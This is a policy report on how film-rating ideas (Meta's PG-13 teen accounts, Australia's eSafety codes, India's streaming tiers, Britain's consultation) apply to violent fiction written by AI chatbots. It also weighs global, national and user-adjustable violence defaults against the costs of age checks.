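Neither OpenAI's test nor the institute's reports results by country or language, so they don't show whether a battle scene in Hindi or Japanese is bloodier than the same scene in English, or whether ChatGPT refuses more often in some languages than in others. These differences are worth checking for because the language models described earlier misjudged French film ratings. A company can write one rule for the whole world and still have a default that varies by region, if training has taught the model to apply the rule more strictly in some languages.

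### Ratings of other chatbots

The Youth AI Safety Institute has also rated OpenAI's competitors. It rates Anthropic's Claude a "moderate risk" and the versions of Google's Gemini for schools, under-13s and teenagers each a "high risk". It rates both xAI's Grok and Meta AI an "unacceptable risk".

These ratings combine safety with matters such as privacy, fairness and transparency, so they do not rank chatbots by how violent their stories are. The failures that counted most against ChatGPT involved mental health. A developer with a loose policy on gore could receive a better rating than one with a strict policy if its chatbot was better at directing a suicidal teenager to a hotline. The institute has also added tests over time, so an older rating may reflect an easier examination.

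## Cases in which film ratings have been applied to AI and online platforms

Meta, the Australian internet industry and the Indian government have each applied parts of a film ratings system to online services, and Meta and the Australian industry included AI. All three copied the age categories without much trouble, but not the way a board decides how violent a particular work is. Meta's use of an American rating also led to a dispute with the rating's owner, and Australia's rules cover almost none of the violent fiction that a chatbot might write.

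### Meta's "PG-13" accounts

On 14 October 2025 Meta, which owns Instagram, announced that Instagram's accounts for teenagers would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". Users under 18 would move automatically to a "13+" setting and would need a parent's permission to leave it. Meta began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada and planned to extend the change worldwide, so teenagers in countries with their own ratings boards would get a setting modelled on an American film rating.

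Meta's announcement, since reworded and now titled *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025), also covers AI. Meta's AI systems should not give teenagers responses that "would feel out of place in a movie rated for ages 13+". Parents can choose a stricter setting called Limited Content, which Meta planned to extend to AI conversations in 2026.

In cinemas PG-13 is only advisory, but Meta's PG-13 setting restricts teenagers until a parent lifts it, which makes it more like an R rating. The setting applies until age 18, a year longer than an R rating does.

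Meta's announcement has little detail about violence. Instagram already hid graphic or disturbing images from teenagers. The new restrictions Meta lists concern strong language, risky stunts and cannabis paraphernalia, and Meta also began blocking searches for "gore". Meta does not explain where acceptable violence ends, so it is unclear whether the beheaded ogre, which could be rated PG-13 or R, would "feel out of place".

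### The MPA's objection and the settlement

The MPA objected on the day of the launch and sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter two weeks later. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*, reports that the MPA used the letter to tell Meta to "immediately and permanently disassociate its Teen Accounts and AI tools" from the ratings. The MPA argued that parents watch an entire film before rating it, whereas Meta appeared to rely heavily on AI or other automation. It said Meta's settings therefore "literally cannot" be guided by PG-13, and that claiming otherwise could erode trust in film ratings.

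Meta replied that it had chosen a standard parents already knew to help them understand what their teenagers would see. It accepted that social media differs from films and said it had never meant to suggest that the MPA was a partner or had rated anything on Instagram.

Software can follow written criteria, such as those in the MPA's guide for parents, without a panel of raters, so "literally cannot" goes too far. But the guide does not settle difficult cases, and a company that copies it still needs its own way of deciding them.

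Meta did consult parents, which brought it closer to the MPA's method than the letter suggests. Parents around the world gave it more than three million ratings of real Instagram posts. In September 2025, Meta asked American and British parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers. Fewer than 2% were posts that most parents judged inappropriate. This measure hides a lot of disagreement, because a post that 45% of parents objected to would count as acceptable. Meta reports no similar exercise for its AI's replies.

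In December 2025 Meta replaced the phrase "guided by PG-13" with "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+". Meta and the Motion Picture Association (MPA) settled on 31 March 2026. According to the MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026), Meta agreed to use "PG-13" much less and to add a disclaimer that the MPA neither rates content on Instagram nor endorses its settings. The terms took effect on 15 April. Meta said its policies for teenagers were not changing, so its chatbot should have given a teenager who asked for a battle scene much the same scene before and after the settlement.

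The best argument that the dispute was needless is that parents lost a familiar shorthand while the content stayed the same. The MPA's worry was still reasonable. If brutal material had slipped through under the PG-13 name, some parents might have trusted the rating less at the cinema. The MPA, which said Meta had not contacted it before the launch, had no way to check Meta's decisions. British streaming services avoid this problem because the BBFC trains their staff or audits their ratings.

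PG-13 is a registered trademark, which gave the MPA a claim over the name but did not stop Meta from using the published criteria. An AI developer could likewise describe a level of violence in its own words, but would be wise to get a board's permission before using the board's label.

### Australia's codes and what counts as violence

Australia has written film categories into enforceable rules for AI. Industry associations drafted nine Age-Restricted Material Codes, which the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered and enforces. Six of them, including those covering generative AI and companion chatbots, took effect on 9 March 2026, when the other three were already in force. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes the material the codes cover as "lawful but awful" content that children should not see.

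Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 sorts online material by how the national classification scheme, which rates films, would classify it. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025) explains that one of these classes includes material that would be rated R18+, such as high-impact violence. The codes require some services to keep such material from anyone under 18.

However, the codes define violence much more narrowly than the film scheme does. eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025), which contains the definitions common to all nine codes, limits "high-impact violence material" to still or moving images that are real or "presented as if they are real" and that show violence or gore in a "shocking, gratuitous or exploitative" way.

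A chatbot can therefore describe the ogre's beheading or the kitchen stabbing in prose, however bloodily, without producing high-impact violence material. A photorealistic video of the stabbing could qualify if the violence was gratuitous, but a cartoon of the beheading presumably would not. A lifelike video of the beheading is harder to classify, because "presented as if they are real" might refer to how an image looks or to whether someone passes it off as genuine.

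This limit applies only to depictions of violence. The codes' category for explicit sexual material covers anything that "describes sexual activity in a high impact manner", which would include a written story. The category for material that encourages or explains how to kill or seriously injure someone is also not limited to images. The codes are therefore stricter about written sex and real instructions for violence than about written gore.

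Older Australian codes and standards cover material that the Classification Board would refuse to classify. They apply to both written and visual depictions of extreme violence "without justification", and they protect adults as well as children. Whether a depiction is justified depends partly on its artistic and literary merit, so violence in a serious novel may be easier to justify than gore for its own sake.

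### Which chatbots the Australian codes cover

The codes do not name particular products. Under eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), an AI service is "high impact" if it can generate any of the restricted kinds of material, unless its safeguards make the risk "immaterial". eSafety interprets "immaterial" as very unlikely, because it considers the consequences almost always significant. It adds that even general-purpose services that clearly prohibit such material usually carry some risk that users will get around the safeguards.

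A general chatbot is thus not automatically covered, but terms of use that forbid gore are not enough to exempt it. Whether it is covered depends on how well its safeguards work, and the company makes the first assessment. If the company concludes that its chatbot is not high impact, it may still have to assess the risk of pornography and self-harm material, but not of violence. Companies that supply models for other businesses to build into their products are in the lowest risk tier. In the earlier example of a drafting tool for horror novelists, the business running the tool would probably bear most of the responsibility, rather than the AI's developer.

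A high-impact service assesses each kind of material separately, according to the risk that Australian children will generate it:

- If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages before they can use the service or generate that material.
- If the risk is moderate, it can either check ages or stop the service from producing that material for anyone. If it chooses to block the material, it must also test its models regularly and correct any problems.
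- If the risk is low, neither duty applies.

Suppose teenagers often use an image generator that readily produces lifelike gore. The risk is probably high, so the company must check ages. If filters that blocked lifelike gore for everyone reduced the risk to moderate, the company could drop the age checks. eSafety says the codes do not stop adults from seeing legal material, but a company may find it cheaper to block that material for adults too than to check ages, as Techland may have done with its Japanese PC players.

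Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, face similar requirements when they are part of a social network. eSafety's *Schedule 4 Social Media Services Core Features Online Safety Code* (2026) uses the same three risk tiers for them. eSafety considers interactive services such as "virtual girlfriend" apps more likely to be high-risk. It cites the classification scheme, under which interactivity can increase impact. Australia's 2025 proposals would largely abandon that principle.

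The Classification Board does not rate any of this output. Each company must develop its own sorting process, "informed by" the Board's. This is realistic at such volumes, but two companies can classify the same picture differently without either necessarily breaking the codes, so the boundary of a national category can vary between products.

### Age checks, penalties and early compliance

Users can no longer pass an age check just by clicking a button to say they are adults. The codes accept photo identification, facial age estimation, credit card checks, a parent's confirmation, and AI that estimates age from other data. They set no minimum accuracy for these methods. ChatGPT's age estimation is therefore an accepted method, although the American tests described earlier suggest that it can miss obvious signs of a young user.

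Search engines follow a milder rule. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, they must blur results containing high-impact violence for anyone not logged in. Adults who log in see the images unblurred unless they choose otherwise. Blurring also lets people see that something is hidden, which a blanket filter in a chatbot may not.

When a company breaches a code, eSafety can first direct it to comply. If the company ignores the direction, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (30,000 penalty units of A$330 each, multiplied by five for a company). *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, an eSafety fact sheet, explains that the regulator looks for systemic failures, not single incidents, and lists AI chatbots among its first priorities for 2026.

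A week before the deadline, Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reviewed the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Nine had introduced or announced age checks, 11 had blanket filters or planned to block Australians, and 30 had taken no apparent steps. Most of the large chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, had started to introduce age checks or filters, but Grok had neither.

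Reuters relied on published policies, company statements and the products' responses to test prompts, so it could have missed preparations that companies had not disclosed. The review also provides little evidence about violence, because it covered text-based products and the codes' violence category covers only images.

Later in March, eSafety published findings on four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. None had meaningful age checks, and most relied on users to state their own age. The report concentrated on sexual content, child exploitation and self-harm. The findings cover July to September 2025, before the codes applied to these services, so they are a baseline and not evidence of breaches.

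After eSafety questioned them, two of the companies made large changes. Character.AI introduced age checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s, and Chub AI withdrew from the country. Both changes affected far more than violent or sexual material. A regional rule can therefore leave users without a whole service, much as players in Japan were left without *The Callisto Protocol*.

In November 2026 the head of eSafety, Julie Inman Grant, argued that company policies and assurances cannot show whether safeguards work. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that she wanted regulators to have more power to examine platforms and AI systems independently. Such power would be particularly useful here because companies decide for themselves whether their risk is immaterial.

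The codes may soon matter less because of a law Parliament passed on 25 November 2026, which requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026), the law covers AI services and allows fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses separate definitions of material harmful to children and separate age-check provisions. It is not yet clear how these will fit with the film-based categories.

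### India's age tiers for streaming

India's Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 require streaming services to put each title in one of five categories: U, U/A 7+, U/A 13+, U/A 16+ or A. Services must display the category with a content descriptor, offer parental locks for titles rated U/A 13+ or higher, and use a reliable age check for A titles.

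The U and A categories came from cinema, but the streaming rules had separate markers at 7, 13 and 16 three years before the film system adopted them.

The streaming services rate their own titles. A viewer who disagrees complains first to the service, then to an industry body, and the government has a further level of oversight. The code for these services also requires them to be cautious about the beliefs and practices of racial and religious groups. Some of the concerns that affected *Santosh* in cinemas therefore apply to streaming, as do concerns about gore. In August 2021 the Bombay High Court suspended the provision that made publishers follow the code, which left its legal force in doubt.

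The tiers probably do not cover chatbots. They apply to a "curated catalogue" of audiovisual content that a publisher owns, licenses or has contracted to show. An AI-made film on a streaming service would need a rating like any other film, but a battle scene that a chatbot writes on request is text and is not part of any catalogue. Video generators are closer to being covered because their output is audiovisual, but the companies that run them still have no finished set of titles to rate.

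An AI company could copy only the parental lock, letting a parent set a child's account to U/A 13+ and protect the setting with a PIN. The company would still have to decide how much violence that setting allowed.

### Britain's consultation on illegal content

Britain is considering new rules for chatbots, but not a film-style limit on lawful violent content. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation that opened on 8 December 2026 and closes on 26 January 2027. The consultation concerns illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and content that encourages suicide.

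Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Online Safety Act already covers chatbots that are regulated services under the Act or part of one. A chatbot that searches the internet may be covered, while one that only generates its own replies and does not let users share them may not be. The government wants to close this gap and is also asking about image, video and audio generators. Companies that broke the resulting duties could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

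Under the proposals, a gory but legal story would still be legal if a chatbot wrote it. The proposals would not require chatbots to distinguish 12-rated from 15-rated material, or give the BBFC a role in rating their output. A developer could therefore comply fully with the new duties and still have no British standard to follow for violent fiction.

### Which parts of film ratings transferred

| Part of the ratings system | Meta | Australia's codes | India's streaming rules |
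|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Used PG-13, then agreed to use it much less | R18+ is a legal reference point, not a label on AI output | Shown with each title |
| Age categories | One default for all under-18s, plus a stricter option | A single limit at 18 | Five categories |
| Threshold for violence | Refers to film criteria but publishes no detailed limit | Starts from high-impact violence, then narrows it to real or realistic images | Stronger violence may receive a higher category |
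| Procedure | Automated moderation, with surveys of parents | Each company's own sorting process | Each service rates its own titles, and viewers can complain |
| Outside control | The MPA, over the use of its label | eSafety, over compliance | Industry bodies and the government |

The age categories transferred most easily because an age means the same thing on any service, but their effect sometimes changed. Meta turned advice to parents into a restriction, and India added parental locks to categories that had only been advice to parents in cinemas.

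Film-rating thresholds for violence transferred badly to AI and online platforms. Meta referred to a standard that relies on a panel's judgement in difficult cases, but it did not publish a substitute for that judgement. Australia's rewritten version of a film category excluded most fiction. India had few detailed limits on violence to carry over.

All three left the rating to the company. This is most likely to work for streaming, because anyone who disagrees with a rating can name the film or show. A regulator who receives a complaint about a chatbot's battle scene may have no fixed work to check.

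## The case for global, national and user-chosen defaults

Few laws specify how bloody a lawful story may be, so an AI company has to decide whose standard to follow. It could give every adult in the world the same kind of battle scene, vary the scene by country, or start with a mild scene and let adults ask for more. For written fiction, the strongest case is for letting adults choose. But the company would have to tell adults from children, and many adults might never change the setting.

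### One standard for everyone

Kaye (2018), then the United Nations' special rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended in a report on social media that companies apply human rights standards at every stage of their work. A passage quoted by the Carter Center describes human rights law as the "authoritative global standard" for expression on platforms, rather than the differing laws of states or the companies' own interests. Douek (2019) writes in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* that this idea had been "fairly out of the mainstream" and that opinion then moved towards it.

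The argument for a global default, applied to fiction, is that people have the same right to write wherever they are. It is hard to see why an adult in Manchester may write a decapitation scene but an adult in Mumbai may not. A standard like the BBFC's test for adults, which restricts only harmful material, also stops a company from banning a scene just because its staff find it revolting.

A single standard also helps a company stand up to governments. Kaye's report describes human rights law as a way for companies to "counter authoritarian demands". *New United Nations report calls on companies* (2018), a response by the human rights group WITNESS, quotes the report's claim that companies "stand on firmer ground" against states if they apply human rights standards even when doing so is against their interests. If a company softens depictions of police violence in one country because it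 thinks local users prefer that, it will find it awkward to refuse when a minister elsewhere asks for the same thing.

Human rights law is hard to use for setting defaults because it mostly concerns when a government may restrict expression. It offers almost no guidance on how much blood to include in a battle scene when the user hasn't specified. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows restrictions that protect public order or morals if they are necessary and set out in law, so two countries could both comply with it and still disagree about gore.

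The company therefore has to fill the gap with somebody's taste, which may be very local. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns against a "Silicon Valley default". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call the problem a "tyranny of the crowdworker", because developers typically trained models on feedback from fewer than 100 people, most of them in the United States. In one project, five contractors supplied half the data. These examples date from the early 2020s, and practice may have improved since. Still, a company that doesn't disclose who rated its violent scenes has no good basis for calling its default a global standard.

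A defender of the global standard can reply that the standard only needs to set what adults may ask for. How much blood to show when the user doesn't specify is a smaller matter, which the company could decide after consulting people in many countries. According to EFF, a digital rights group, Kaye recommended this kind of consultation, urging companies to listen to users, particularly in the Global South, because rules that look harmless can have "hyper-local" effects. This is a good reply, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that one starting level is right for the whole world.

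### Defaults set by country

The first argument for national defaults is that a parliament has more authority to choose them than an AI company's policy team, because it answers to the people who live under its laws. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2017 that people on the coast should not decide everyone else's values, according to TheBlaze's *Facebook CEO* (2017). Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about platform rules from their survey of eight countries.

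Local raters are also more likely to notice material such as an insult to a religious community. Some proposals go beyond changing a setting. Kirk and colleagues mention a call from Britain's Alan Turing Institute for a "sovereign LLM", a national language model nicknamed "ChatGB".

But a company that defers to national standards may end up enforcing state censorship. Lawfare points out that a promise to obey local law causes problems when the law is vague or violates human rights. Companies then often decide based on commercial considerations and how much pressure the government can apply. Two supreme court cases show how much the meaning of "follow local law" can vary.

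### What the Indian and American courts decided

In 1968 the Indian journalist and filmmaker K. A. Abbas made a 16-minute documentary contrasting the lives of rich and poor in four cities. It included a brief, blurred shot of Bombay's red-light district. The censors wanted to restrict the film to adults, but the central government offered a certificate for all ages if Abbas made cuts. Once the case reached court, the government dropped its demand for cuts. Abbas continued the case to challenge pre-release film censorship itself.

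The Supreme Court of India ruled against him on that point in *K. A. Abbas vs. The Union of India & Anr* (1970). It held that the constitution allowed such censorship because films stir the emotions more deeply than other art and children imitate what they see. But the court also criticised the government's instructions to censors for containing nothing to protect art. One of its examples was the Persian ruler Nadir Shah's sack of Delhi in 1739. The judges thought a film might show the carnage if it did so delicately and as part of an artistic portrayal. They asked whether filmmakers had to leave out his heaps of skulls, since that would mean presenting history without the truth.

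In the United States, a 2005 California law banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Brown, et al. v. Entertainment Merchants Assn. et al* (2011). Five of the nine justices found no American tradition of specially restricting children's access to depictions of violence. They pointed to *Grimm's Fairy Tales*, in which Snow White's wicked queen has to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies. They also wrote that "disgust is not a valid basis for restricting expression".

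California could not show that violent games directly harmed children. The psychologist whose research the state mainly relied on had testified that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects. The law also let a child have any of the games if a parent, aunt or uncle agreed, and the majority thought that was the wrong way to deal with a serious danger. The majority also found that the industry's voluntary ratings already gave parents most of the help they needed.

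Two other justices agreed with the result only because the law was imprecise. One of them, Samuel Alito, warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. The majority had reasoned that a player's control over the violence makes a game different from a book only in degree. An AI user has much more control than a player, so Alito's warning may apply better to chatbots than to games.

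The two cases are only partly comparable, because one was about selling games to minors, the other was about showing films to anyone, and they were 41 years apart. Both concern what a government may do, so neither determines what a private company's model has to write. Even so, a company that took its defaults from national courts would get very different instructions in each country. It would get almost none about fictional violence in the United States, even for children, while in India it would find support for checking in advance what adults see, on grounds that include public order and friendly relations with other countries.

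However, the Indian judgment gives a company little reason to restrict prose. The judges defended strict treatment of films partly by contrasting them with books, whose readers are "not so deeply stirred". They thought Goya's etchings of the horrors of war would be more horrifying in colour, with sound and movement. A chatbot's written battle scene has no sound or movement, so a company that applied India's film rules to written stories would be stricter than the judgment requires. Censorship could easily enter a default this way, without any official asking for it, because a company nervously guessed what a government wants.

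Supporters of national defaults can answer this by separating law from taste. The company would obey a binding law only where it covers the medium, and would tell users what it had left out, as OpenAI's rules already require. Local taste could change how much blood a story contains, but not its subject. For example, an Indian default could include fewer severed limbs but could not cut back on portrayals of police brutality.

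That would mean knowingly ignoring the objections that kept *Santosh* out of Indian cinemas. It might also cost money. WITNESS argues that companies should resist laws and requests that violate human rights, even when this hurts their profits. A company unwilling to lose access to a country cannot rely on this defence of national defaults.

### Travellers, migrants and minorities

Suppose a British novelist spends two weeks in Mumbai while writing a war novel. If the default depends on where she connects to the internet, the AI will write milder violence for her when she arrives. If it depends on where she opened her account, she keeps her usual setting, but a nurse who moved from India to Manchester years ago may still have India's default. The company could let both of them choose a region, which would make the setting user-chosen except where local law requires something else.

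Inferring a user's culture from personal data would be worse. A surname, for example, is poor evidence of how much violence someone wants in a story. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) warn that geographic or demographic assumptions can put people into categories they never agreed to.

Minorities within a country have a similar problem, and they can be large. A tenth of India's population is more than 140 million people, about twice the population of Britain. A default that suits the majority may also weaken the stories a minority most wants to tell. If a writer from an oppressed caste describes a massacre of her own community and the model blurs the injuries, the crime looks smaller. Kirk and colleagues note that minorities may have to do more work than others to adapt a system's defaults to their needs. Saving a setting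 once would take much less effort than asking in every conversation.

### Letting adults choose

OpenAI says its general aim is to "maximize user freedom and developer control within safety constraints". It expects AI to become as basic as internet infrastructure, and concludes that it should restrict intellectual freedom only where necessary for the wide range of people who will use AI. OpenAI's rule on extreme gore, which users can't change, fits this aim rather badly.

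The argument for letting users choose is particularly strong for fiction. Adults in the same country disagree so much about violence that any fixed level will be wrong for many of them. An adult who asks for a violent scene also usually knows why she wants it, and she is often the only person who will read it.

User choice needs limits, and Kirk and colleagues propose a system with three layers. The law rules out some material, such as incitement to genocide. Each company may also restrict lawful material that it considers risky or that people disagree about. Users control whatever is left, but they cannot override the company or the law.

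The proposal gives users control over things like reading difficulty and style, but it doesn't settle whether they should control gore. A company could accept the whole framework and still refuse to produce graphic battle scenes for any adult. The decision could depend on whom the material affects. A page about an invented soldier's wounds mainly affects its reader, who can stop reading. A lifelike video of a named neighbour being stabbed also affects the neighbour, which justifies a limit that the user can't remove.

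Research on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to make one model serve people with different values, suggests how choice might work in practice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three approaches:

- Overton pluralism: The model gives the full range of reasonable answers. It might offer a battle in several versions, from smoke on the horizon to open wounds.
- Steerable pluralism: The model follows a particular perspective when asked. A saved violence setting would work this way.
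- Distributional pluralism: The model's answers match the spread of views in a population. If 30% of Indian adults preferred graphic battles, 30% of the battles it wrote for India would be graphic.

The distributional approach would work badly for violence because each reader would get a more or less random amount of gore, and a parent could never rely on the result. Combining the other two approaches would work better. When a user first asked for a violent scene, the model could offer a few short samples and then remember which one the user preferred.

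All of this still leaves the company in charge. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's rules, Zvi observes that whoever controls the highest level of instructions "ultimately has full control". An adult's right to choose graphic violence would last only as long as the company allowed it, and a government that wanted to remove that right would need to persuade only the company. Publishing the limits and announcing changes in advance would at least make such a change visible.

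### How often people keep the default

If most people never change the setting, the company has in effect chosen for them. Research on defaults suggests this is a real risk, though its size is uncertain. A meta-analysis described by Columbia Business School combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that preselecting an option shifted decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations. For an evenly balanced choice between two options, that means roughly 63% of people pick an option when it is the default and 37% pick it when the other one is. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated a similar effect of 0.58, but from only 14 results, and the true figure could plausibly range from 0.17 to 1.00.

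Publication bias may have inflated these averages, as it may have in the experiments on violent games. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) tried to correct for it in a large collection of studies of "nudges", or changes to how a choice is presented. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. It therefore remains unclear whether nudges of this type work on average.

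Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes how people have read that result. In the original data, 91% of the effects were positive. The correction produces an average near zero largely because it assumes that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies many unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, or most nudges may help slightly and a few help a lot. Using a method without that assumption, Replication Index estimates that about 72% of the statistically significant positive findings would hold up if researchers repeated the studies exactly. Both sides accept that effects vary greatly between nudges, so the average is a poor guide to any particular default.

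*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. If the same is true of violence settings, a horror novelist given a mild default will look for the graphic option, while someone with no strong preference will keep the default and lose little. The people who would lose most are those who want stronger scenes but don't realise they can have them.

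None of these studies tested violence settings in a chatbot, where a dissatisfied user can ask for another version. A developer could test this by randomly assigning adults to start on a mild or moderate setting, then checking which setting each group was using a month later. If nearly everyone kept their starting setting, the developer should ask users to choose rather than choosing for them.

### What proof of age costs

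A setting for adults protects children only if the service can tell who is an adult, and every method of checking has a drawback. A photo of an identity document can connect a person's legal name to the stories they ask for. A novelist writing about a massacre by her own country's soldiers might have good reason to fear that. Estimating age from a face doesn't require a name, but it still requires a picture and will misjudge some people close to 18. A credit card check shuts out adults who have no card. Software that estimates age from conversations has to analyse what people write, including people who never wanted a violent story.

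Kirk and colleagues warn that collecting more personal information increases the risk of profiling and security breaches. They also worry that people who can't afford or access personalised AI will miss its benefits. Age checks could add to that exclusion, for instance by turning away migrants whose documents the system doesn't recognise.

A company can reduce these burdens by checking age only when someone asks for the graphic setting. Anyone content with moderate battles would never have to prove their age. An outside service could do the check and tell the AI company only whether the person is over 18, not their name or date of birth.

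The company also has to decide how many children it will accept getting past its age check. In the American case, a dissenting justice objected that about 20% of under-17s could still buy M-rated games. The majority replied that some gap in compliance is unavoidable, and cited a study suggesting that about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to customers below the drinking age. A fairly simple check might be enough for written gore, where the evidence of harm is weak, but a generator of lifelike violent video would need a better one.

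### Four designs compared

In the table below, a "single" design has one fixed level of violence for the whole world, and a "regional" design has one fixed level for each country. Both set hard limits that users cannot change. In the other two designs, the level is a default that adults can change. All four would follow any binding local law and refuse to give usable instructions for real violence.

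| | Single | Regional | User-adjustable | Regional with user adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Treats everyone alike, but according to one company's taste | May reflect the local majority, or the local censor | Adults decide, within limits the company sets | Reflects local taste, and adults who disagree can opt out |
| Protection of minors | Good only if everyone gets a mild level | Good only where the national level is mild | Depends on age checks | Depends on age checks |
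| Artistic freedom | Low if the level is mild | Depends on where the writer is | High for adults who pass the check | High for adults who pass the check |
| Ease of evasion | Users have to switch to another system | Easy, by appearing to be in another country | A false age or an adult's account | The same; changing country gains an adult little |
| Cost | Lowest | Research and legal advice for each country | Age checks, and tests at every level | Highest, though a shared scale reduces it |

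No single fixed level suits both a horror novelist and a 14-year-old. A regional design has the same problem within every country. Adjustable designs avoid it, but they depend on age checks that may not work well.

Evasion matters less than it may seem, because a default matters most to people who are not trying to get around it. Zvi quotes a commenter who believes that openly available models, which will write whatever people ask for, have made most of OpenAI's rules irrelevant. Zvi disagrees because a company still wants its own model to be useful and safe.

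Regional default levels that users can adjust could take less work than expected. If each of 50 countries defined its own four levels, the developer would have 200 settings to test. If all of them shared the same four levels and differed only in where users started, the developer would have four levels to test in each language, plus a list of 50 starting points.

### A massacre in Delhi

Suppose a 45-year-old novelist in Pune is writing about the sack of Delhi in 1739. She asks an AI system to describe the massacre as a cloth merchant sees it, with nothing softened. She wants a 4 on the earlier 0-to-4 scale for injury detail. The levels below are invented.

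If the level is 2 for everyone, she gets smoke, screaming and bodies in the street, but no description of the wounds. A novelist in Manchester who makes the same request gets much the same scene. The company could raise everyone's level to 4, but then a 14-year-old could also get the full massacre.

Suppose the company uses regional levels and sets India at 1 and Britain at 3. The novelist in Manchester can then describe Delhi's history more fully than the one in Pune, although India's Supreme Court thought that even a film could be allowed to show this carnage. If the company also copied the communal hostility rules from India's film guidelines, the model might be vague about who killed whom. The novelist in Pune could get the British version by connecting through London, but only if she realised that her location was limiting the model's answers.

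With a user-adjustable default, the model starts at 2 and includes a note that adults can choose a more graphic version. She proves her age once, chooses 4 and gets the scene she asked for. If her teenage nephew borrows her laptop, he can get the same level of violence unless she has protected the setting with a PIN.

With a regional starting point that she can change, the model starts at 1 and she still ends up at 4, so the lower starting point makes no difference to her. It matters for an Indian user who asks for a battle and has no particular view about the blood. That user might be happier with a 1 than a 2, but the company has almost no survey evidence from India on this, so a separate Indian starting point would be a guess about 1.4 billion people.

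The medium would affect her more than which of the two adjustable designs she used. If she used a video generator to turn the chapter into a film, the court's reasons for treating films strictly would apply to it. She would also need a CBFC certificate to show it publicly in India, whatever level of violence she had chosen.
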